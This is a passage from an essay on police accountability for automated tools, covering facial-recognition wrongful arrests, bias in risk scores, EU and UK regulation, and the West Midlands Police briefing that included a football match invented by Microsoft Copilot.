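The police lost control between the match and the arrest. A match is a reason to investigate somebody, but nobody investigated enough to find out where she had been. Several people could have stopped the case, which may have made it easier for each to assume somebody else had checked. Fargo's police first said they had used the right safeguards, and their chief apologised a week later.

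Shaun Thompson's case went wrong at a later step. In February 2024 a live system near London Bridge matched him with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Holgate and Farbey note that the officers doubted whether he was the man on the watchlist. They questioned him anyway, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He later received a settlement. The officers suspected a mistake, as a human check is supposed to ensure, but their doubts made too little difference to how they treated him, and he still had to prove that the machine was wrong.

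In the third case, the human reviewers got the answer right. Some American schools use software that searches camera footage for guns and sends possible sightings to a person. In October 2025, one of these systems flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old sitting outside his school in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been holding an empty crisp packet. The school district's security staff looked at the alert, saw no gun and cancelled it. The principal did not realise it had been cancelled and told the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, made Allen kneel, and handcuffed and searched him.

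The failure was in communication. A second reviewer would have made no difference, because the first had already reached the right conclusion. The cancellation needed to reach everyone who could send armed officers. Omnilert, the software's supplier, said the process had worked as intended. This may be true of Omnilert's own part, but what happened to Allen also depended on the principal and the police.

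### A chance to contest the decision

Thompson could at least argue with the officers in front of him, while Lipps had to prove her innocence from jail. To contest a match, a person must quickly learn that the police relied on one, see the pictures, and reach someone with the authority to drop the case. Rubel and colleagues devote a chapter to the information people are owed about automated decisions. This information helps people understand what is happening to them as well as challenge it.

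Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023, partly because of a facial recognition match. She spent ten hours in jail. The police had put her photograph in a line-up, and the victim picked her out. That choice was not independent evidence, because a face search finds people who resemble the culprit, and a witness may well pick the same wrong person as the software.

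Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigation, not the technology, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023). To his credit, he avoided what Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call agency laundering, in which people obscure their own responsibility by attributing a decision to a machine. Despite his admission that officers had made mistakes, a judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025).

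A judge who has to approve a warrant can prevent a wrongful arrest, but only if the police tell her what they know. Robert Dillon is suing because police arrested him for a crime in a city he says he had never visited. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) alleges that officers used a false face match to get the warrant and concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists similar American cases. The list is probably incomplete, because some people may never learn that a face match led the police to them.

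### Who bears the errors?

False alerts in London are rare, but they have disproportionately affected black people. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the live facial recognition system falsely flagged ten people, eight of whom were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers stopped six of the ten and arrested none. The sample is small, and black people may have made up a large share of those who passed the cameras. But even if that share were 40%, the probability of eight or more of the ten being black by chance would be only about 1%.

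The software may be worse at distinguishing black faces, or the watchlist may contain a disproportionate number of them. A passer-by is most likely to match somebody who looks like her, so such a watchlist could produce unequal errors even if the software were equally good with every face.

Some software performs worse for some groups. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports good test results for newer programs, but large differences between groups for an older one made by Cognitec, which British police used for retrospective searches. In tests published in December 2025, the Cognitec program at one setting wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people.

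Risk scores can also distribute errors unequally, even when a given score means the same thing for everybody. Rubel and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of COMPAS, in which 80% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of people with a low score do. Suppose it scores 100 black and 100 white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 80, of whom 64 reoffend | 20, of whom 16 reoffend |
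| Low score | 20, of whom 4 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Do not reoffend | 32 | 68 |
| Do not reoffend but had a high score | 16 (50%) | 4 (6%) |

A judge who sees a high score can draw the same conclusion about a black defendant as about a white one. But a black defendant who will not reoffend has a 50% chance of getting a high score, compared with 6% for a white defendant who will not reoffend. The developer of COMPAS defended it by arguing that its scores meant the same for both groups, while the news organisation ProPublica criticised it for the difference in mistaken high scores. When measured reoffending differs between groups, a score usually can't meet both standards of fairness. Measured reoffending also depends on whom the police arrest. Rubel and colleagues conclude that a difference between groups does not settle whether a system is unfair, and ask instead whether the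 system adds to a burden that a group already carries.

### Living with the possibility of a stop

*Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* explains why many police stops can harm autonomy more than the length of one mistaken stop, which may be only a few minutes, would suggest. New York City's police stopped people in the street over 4.4 million times between 2004 and 2012. Only 6% of the stops led to an arrest and another 6% to a summons, and 98.5% of searches for weapons found none. Black people made up 23% of the city's population but 52% of the people stopped.

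Although each stop was short, residents, especially black and Hispanic residents, could go about their lives undisturbed only as long as the police chose to let them. Even people the police never stopped might have to plan their routes or clothes around the possibility. On Marina Oshana's theory of autonomy, this kind of dependence on other people's goodwill is enough to reduce a person's autonomy. London's cameras cause far fewer mistaken stops than New York's officers did, so the comparison is a warning about scale and arbitrary power, but it doesn't show that face recognition already has the same effect.

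Surveillance could also discourage people from doing legal things. Carlo often organises or attends protests and is concerned about the police scanning faces at them. Deployment records don't include people who stay at home for this reason, so researchers have to look for the effect in other ways. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that fewer people read terrorism-related Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American online surveillance. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police used live face recognition. Penney's study didn't involve cameras, and the survey only asked people what they would do, so together they make some effect on lawful behaviour plausible without showing how large it is.

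The effect is more direct when the authorities use cameras to enforce rules about how people live. *Automating Autonomy* (Boro, Lucchini and Lagos, 2025) describes how officials in Iran used traffic camera footage to penalise women who drove without a proper headscarf. In India, cameras intended to keep women safe also helped enforce traditional expectations about what women wear and where they go. Officials in such cases may have excellent control of the cameras, and the women have less control over their own lives as a result.

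### What people gain from effective policing

Crime reduces people's autonomy too. On Oshana's account, autonomy requires a basic level of social and psychological security, because a person without it is vulnerable to whatever others decide to do to her. That threat can come from a violent former partner as much as from a police officer. A woman who gives up an evening class because he waits outside has lost an option that mattered to her. If the police arrest him and she returns to the class, they have made her more autonomous, even if she never agreed to the camera they used to find him.

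London's police report many arrests of this kind. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in a year. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including people suspected of rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. The force also ran a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, with cameras on street furniture instead of vans. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* reports that crime fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

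The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence that the cameras make a neighbourhood safer, because the police did not compare Croydon with a similar place without them. Crime might have fallen anyway or moved elsewhere, and the officers waiting to respond to alerts may have deterred some of it just by being there. The benefits also vary by location. The railway trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, and its alerts led to no arrests.

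A Croydon resident doesn't know whether an arrest will protect her or officers will stop her by mistake. She could reasonably endorse a small risk of a short, polite stop for a real gain in safety. She could not reasonably endorse a rule that let the police jail her for months because of a match, since checking where she was at the time would take little effort and make nobody less safe. A black resident may value safe streets just as much as she does. But if most of the false alerts fall on people like him, the police are asking him to accept a greater risk than his neighbours for the same gain in safety.

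## What would a higher standard of responsibility require of the police?

A Croydon resident can reasonably accept a small risk of a mistaken stop only if somebody keeps it small. She can't do that herself, and the police force, not the officer who stops her, chose the cameras, the watchlist and the threshold. As the deployer, the force also decides whether to use a tool at all, what evidence to ask for first, and how much time officers get to check the results. If more automation calls for a stricter standard of responsibility, that standard should apply to the force before it applies to any one officer.

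### Reckless automation

In *Reckless Automation in Policing*, Joh (2022) argues that American police departments can be reckless in deciding to adopt automated tools, before any officer decides whether to act on a tool's output. She uses the criminal law definition of recklessness, which is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Each of the more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States can try out new technology on the people it polices, sometimes without telling them. Those people are often poor, black or brown residents whom the police already watch closely.

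Joh's examples include Chicago, where the police began in 2012 to score people on how likely they were to commit or suffer gun violence within 18 months. Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, whether or not they had been convicted. By 2018 nearly 400,000 people had one, including most black men in the city aged 20 to 29. Officers visited people with high scores at home, officially to put them in touch with social services, and a high score may have led to harsher charges after a later arrest. The department ended the programme in November 2019, and the city's inspector general reported in 2020 that the scores were unreliable.

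Joh proposes that we think of such programmes as experiments on human beings. The Los Angeles police already talked this way when they called the time an officer spent in a predicted hotspot the "dosage". American rules for medical research draw on the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated and lied to them about it. The report has three principles:

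- **Respect for persons:** researchers need the informed consent of the people they study.
- **Beneficence:** they must weigh the likely benefits against the likely harms before they start.
- **Justice:** they must not load the risks onto people who are merely convenient to study.

Police departments usually consider none of these before they adopt a tool, according to Joh. She does not want to copy the system of medical ethics boards, and the police cannot rely on consent as researchers do. A department could still tell residents about a trial and ask for their views before it begins. The comparison also suggests, though Joh does not spell this out, that a trial of a police tool such as Chicago's scores, which were in use for about seven years, should have an end date and a measure of success. Medical trials have both, and their organisers stop them early if they do too much harm.

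Joh's word "reckless" causes a difficulty because a department can consciously disregard a risk only if it knows about it. An inspector's finding in 2020 does not show what Chicago's police knew in 2012. In Michigan, the company that supplied the state police with face recognition did not measure its systems for accuracy or bias. A department that buys such a product and asks no questions may be only negligent, so under Joh's standard it would benefit from staying ignorant. A duty to test each tool before using it would remove this advantage. Joh proposes neither such a duty nor a penalty, so she identifies who should answer for a bad tool but does not explain how to hold them to account.

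### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between suppliers and deployers. It classes many police tools as high-risk, including face recognition and some programs that assess how likely a person is to offend. The supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

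These duties fall on the organisations that can provide what an overseer needs. But a police force could meet them formally by sending officers on a course and writing their authority into a policy. The Act does not require the force to measure how many errors its officers catch, which is roughly the evidence Ben Green would demand before letting an agency rely on human oversight.

For face recognition, the Act adds a more specific check, which bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose, as an invented example, that one reviewer would wrongly accept 40 of every 100 false matches. If a second reviewer makes mistakes independently at the same rate, the pair will accept only 16. If she sees her colleague's answer and always agrees with it, they will still accept 40. Even careful reviewers would probably end up somewhere in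 between, because a face that misleads one person is likely to mislead another. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared the pictures themselves before the mistaken arrest of Alvi Choudhury in January 2026. The Act also lets national lawmakers exempt the police from the two-person check where they consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a mistake can put someone in custody.

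The Act's limit on predicting crime doesn't depend on an officer's vigilance. It bans systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether she will commit a crime. A system may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. VioGén is probably permitted, since it starts from a report of actual violence. Chicago's list would be much harder to defend. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, even though the officers who follow them will stop people.

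The ban has applied since February 2025. The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for police systems. Each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies. A French or Spanish police force could therefore face only a weak penalty for breaching a clear duty, even if a private company could receive a large fine for the same breach.

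### Signing for a machine's report

American states have begun to regulate police reports written with AI. A 2025 Utah law requires such a report to carry a disclaimer and the officer to certify that she has checked it for accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, also requires a notice and a signature. In addition, it requires the department to keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on.

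The Utah rule puts most of the burden on the officer. Her signature makes it easier to blame her for a false statement, but it gives her no more time to find one, and it doesn't show whether she compared the draft with the recording or just scrolled to the end. California puts part of the burden on the department. A defendant's lawyer can compare the draft, the final report and the video, but this won't always reveal whether the officer read the draft properly. A department could learn more by also recording how long she had the draft open.

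Officers can also misuse a program that they fully control. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, describes a detective in Derbyshire, England, who allegedly told a chatbot to make victims' statements as powerful as possible and to write briefings that would persuade prosecutors to bring charges. Several rape convictions are now under review. The detective could readily have signed a certificate of accuracy, so exposing this kind of misuse would require a record of the instructions he or she typed.

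### British promises and a British bill

Britain has relied mostly on promises. In 2023 all the police chiefs in England and Wales signed a covenant to use AI transparently, accountably and responsibly. The 2025 AIPAS guidance on how forces can be accountable for AI is no more legally binding than the covenant. Both rightly place the duty on the force and its chief, but neither gives people anywhere to complain if they think the force has broken its promise. Cardoso, of the civil liberties group Liberty, says the public is still waiting for the chiefs to keep their word, and cites a map showing more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales.

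The government now plans to replace some of these promises with law. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog, a statutory code of practice and compulsory independent testing for bias. Police could use face recognition only where they believed wanted people might be present. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology. A force that ignored the rules could therefore lose the technology, whereas today it mainly risks criticism or a lawsuit from somebody it has already harmed.

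However, forces would still choose their own deployments. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that twelve campaign groups want a judge or an independent authority to approve each use of live cameras. The EU's AI Act already generally requires this for live face recognition in public places, and limits its use to purposes such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Approval could become a formality if one judge had to approve dozens of nearly identical requests a week. But the force would at least have to explain to somebody beforehand whom it expected to find and why it needed cameras to find them.

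In mid-November the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill, which will contain the new rules, before Parliament. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards would be in the law itself and which only in the code. He also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. Those resources matter a great deal because a watchdog with a handful of staff could read the policies of the 43 forces in England and Wales but could hardly find out what their officers do.

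### Can the police wait for a law?

Sir Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, argued in June 2026 that policing will fail if it has to wait for new legislation each time somebody invents a tool or finds a new use for data. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that Parliament moves too slowly to keep up with technology. He also wanted a radical overhaul of public purchasing. He said it delivers tools months or years after the police need them, while criminals have no procurement rules to follow.

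Liberty replied the same day. Its director of external relations agreed with Rowley that Britain needs strong legislation that will not go out of date, and asked why his force was expanding its use of surveillance before that legislation existed (Liberty, 2026). A week later Cardoso conceded that a separate law for each tool would be impractical. She called for one general law that could adapt to new technology, rules on what the police may buy, and a regulator with power to hold them to account.

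The two sides therefore agree on more than their tone suggests. Rowley's argument is a good one against passing a separate law for each tool, but not against a general law, under which he would not have to wait for Parliament when the next tool arrives. The government seems to have accepted this. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes a single framework that will also cover "similar technologies" and give the police specific powers as well as obligations.

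They still disagree about what the police should do in the meantime. Rowley can point out that ministers first announced a law on face recognition in July 2025 and had produced no bill 16 months later. If London's police had switched off their cameras for that period, they would have missed hundreds of arrests, including some of dangerous men. Liberty can answer that the government also paid to triple the number of camera vans during those months, and that a tool becomes harder to restrict once every force depends on it. Some former officers share this unease. In *Who governs the algorithm?*, Winch (2026) notes that nobody would expect the police to receive new legal powers without parliamentary scrutiny, and asks why AI should be any different.

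Cardoso suggests that the government could refuse to fund a new tool until the police force had shown that the tool was effective, safe and compatible with people's rights. This condition would not need to wait for Parliament. It would also meet Rowley's objection about speed, because a force with good evidence could go ahead at once. Forces would have to test their tools, a duty missing from Joh's argument.

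Her choice of regulator is less convincing: PoliceAI, a national centre that the government launched in June 2026. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* announces £75 million over three years for the centre to develop AI tools and spread them to every force, and predicts that it will free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers. An organisation with that target would find it awkward to report that a tool should never have been released. The government's later plan for a separate watchdog avoids this conflict.

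### The match that never took place

The planned law would probably do nothing about ordinary chatbots, but one was involved in the best-documented recent failure of British police AI, in which West Midlands Police gave false information about supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv. Two official inquiries have reconstructed most of what happened. The formal decision belonged to a safety advisory group set up by Birmingham City Council, and the police advised it.

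| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Police brief the group in person, with no serious errors |
| 10 October | The officer in overall command sends the group's chair a letter; an AI search supplied some of its questionable claims |
| 16 October | After another spoken briefing, the group decides that Maccabi supporters should get no tickets |
| 24 October | Police give the group a written report for a fresh look at the decision; it mentions the invented match against West Ham |
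| 6 November | Aston Villa play Maccabi Tel Aviv without away supporters |
| 1 December and 6 January | The chief constable, Craig Guildford, tells MPs that AI did not produce the error |
| 12 January 2026 | Guildford writes to the MPs that it came from Microsoft Copilot |

The match that Copilot invented first appeared eight days after the group had decided on the ban. This rules out the popular account, found in Cardoso, that the ban was based on intelligence Copilot had made up. The AI material in the earlier letter may have had some influence. Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that the police did not repeat the letter's errors in their briefing of 16 October, but thought that the commanders would have had them in mind. The police also had reliable intelligence that some local people were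 talking about arming themselves against the visitors, so the group might well have reached the same decision with accurate information.

People also made errors without Copilot. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report and traces only the invented match to Copilot, though the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the false claims about disorder at an earlier match in Amsterdam had also begun with a Copilot query. The written report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been on duty in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the real number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". Cooke and the MPs both concluded that the force had looked for evidence to confirm what it already believed about the supporters.

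### Who checked, and who answered

Many people were in a position to check the report. The commander in charge of planning wrote it, and the most senior level of the force approved it. The force had a specialist intelligence team for this purpose, but some of the material never went through it, and the officer who led on intelligence did not help prepare the report. The safety group asked for clearer reasons and then accepted what it got. The elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, reviewed the force's account of Amsterdam and raised no concerns about it in his November letter to the MPs. The obvious check was to ask the Dutch police, which journalists at *The Sunday Times* finally did more than two weeks after the match.

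Each of these people could assume that somebody else had done the work. Foster told MPs that the safety group was accountable for the ban, because the police had only advised it. But Cooke found that the police had argued so strongly that the group had little or no choice. The group had the authority to decide and the police had the information, much like the arrangement between the engineers and managers at the third ambulance service.

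A rule requiring officers to write the source beside every factual claim in a briefing might have helped here. The word "Copilot" next to the West Ham match would have given somebody a reason to check it, and the officer approving the report could have seen which claims had come through the intelligence team. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police also threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so nobody can now establish exactly what the Dutch said.

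Guildford twice gave the MPs wrong answers. He first blamed "social media scraping" and then a Google search, and said that his force did not use AI. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because his staff had not told him otherwise. But people in the force knew by the time he gave evidence in January, and the committee criticised him for failing to find out after MPs had asked him directly. A chief who doesn't know that his staff use a tool can't limit how they use it or explain it afterwards.

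Guildford retired in January 2026. Foster had the power to dismiss him but did not, and said that he had acted with honour. The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reports that three days later Foster referred him to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog. By August the IOPC was investigating five people (IOPC, 2026). It was investigating three of them for possible gross misconduct: Guildford, a senior officer who led the work on the briefing, and a member of staff. It was investigating the other two, both senior officers, for misconduct, which is less serious. The investigations will not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

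The researcher allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. If that is true, the researcher deserves some of the blame, especially as nobody had authorised the use of Copilot. But the researcher did not approve the report, bypass the intelligence team or decide how strongly to press the case against the supporters. It would be a moral crumple zone if the case ended with the researcher losing a job and the senior officers receiving advice. So far the watchdog has avoided this outcome by investigating people at each level for what they controlled.

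The force's new leader suspended the use of Copilot (The Jewish Chronicle, *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*). This was understandable, but the chair of the parliamentary committee told the House of Commons that the force had still been considering whether to allow AI when somebody used it anyway (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A ban does not stop people who already use a tool without permission, and it may make them less willing to admit where a claim came from.

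### A committee that judges tools first

West Midlands Police already had one of Britain's best-known arrangements for examining new technology. A panel of experts and members of the public advises the chief constable and the commissioner on data projects that the force's analytics laboratory proposes. Winch, a former superintendent in the force, recommends it as a model for the country.

The panel has made a difference in at least one important case. In 2020, under an earlier name, it considered a system for predicting who would commit serious violence with a gun or a knife. The developers themselves had found a coding error that made the system look much more accurate than it was, but they had to report it to the panel's members, who were outsiders with no stake in the project. The members unanimously rejected the system, and the police stopped developing it in that form without ever using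 it in operations. The public could learn about the error from the panel's published papers, whereas in Chicago the public had to wait for an inspector's report after the scores had been in use for years.

The panel can only advise, though. Unlike a medical ethics board, which can prevent a study from starting, it cannot stop a chief constable from going ahead against its advice. Doing so may bring bad publicity, which is a real deterrent as long as someone notices. To bind itself more tightly, a force could promise to publish its reasons whenever it rejected the panel's advice, or agree not to use a tool without the panel's approval.

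The panel also reviews only what the force brings to it. Staff are not proposing a data project when they type a question into Copilot, so the panel had nothing to examine. Review before use works for tools that a force deliberately builds or buys, but it is much less suited to general-purpose software that is installed on every office computer and that people can use for any purpose.

A police force can even leave its ethics committee with nothing to review. Cardoso describes an investigation by Liberty's journalists, which found that Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council had built models that gave risk scores to adults and children, using a database that covered more than 90% of Bristol's population. The data included mental health records and whether children received free school meals. The police said they had an ethics group to review such systems, but records released in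 2023 showed that it had never met, because the force had not identified any model that raised ethical issues. After years of use, the police and the council quietly shut down two of the models because the scores were inaccurate. Bristol's residents could not object to any of this because nobody had told them about it. For such a committee to protect them, somebody outside the force would have to decide which tools it examines.
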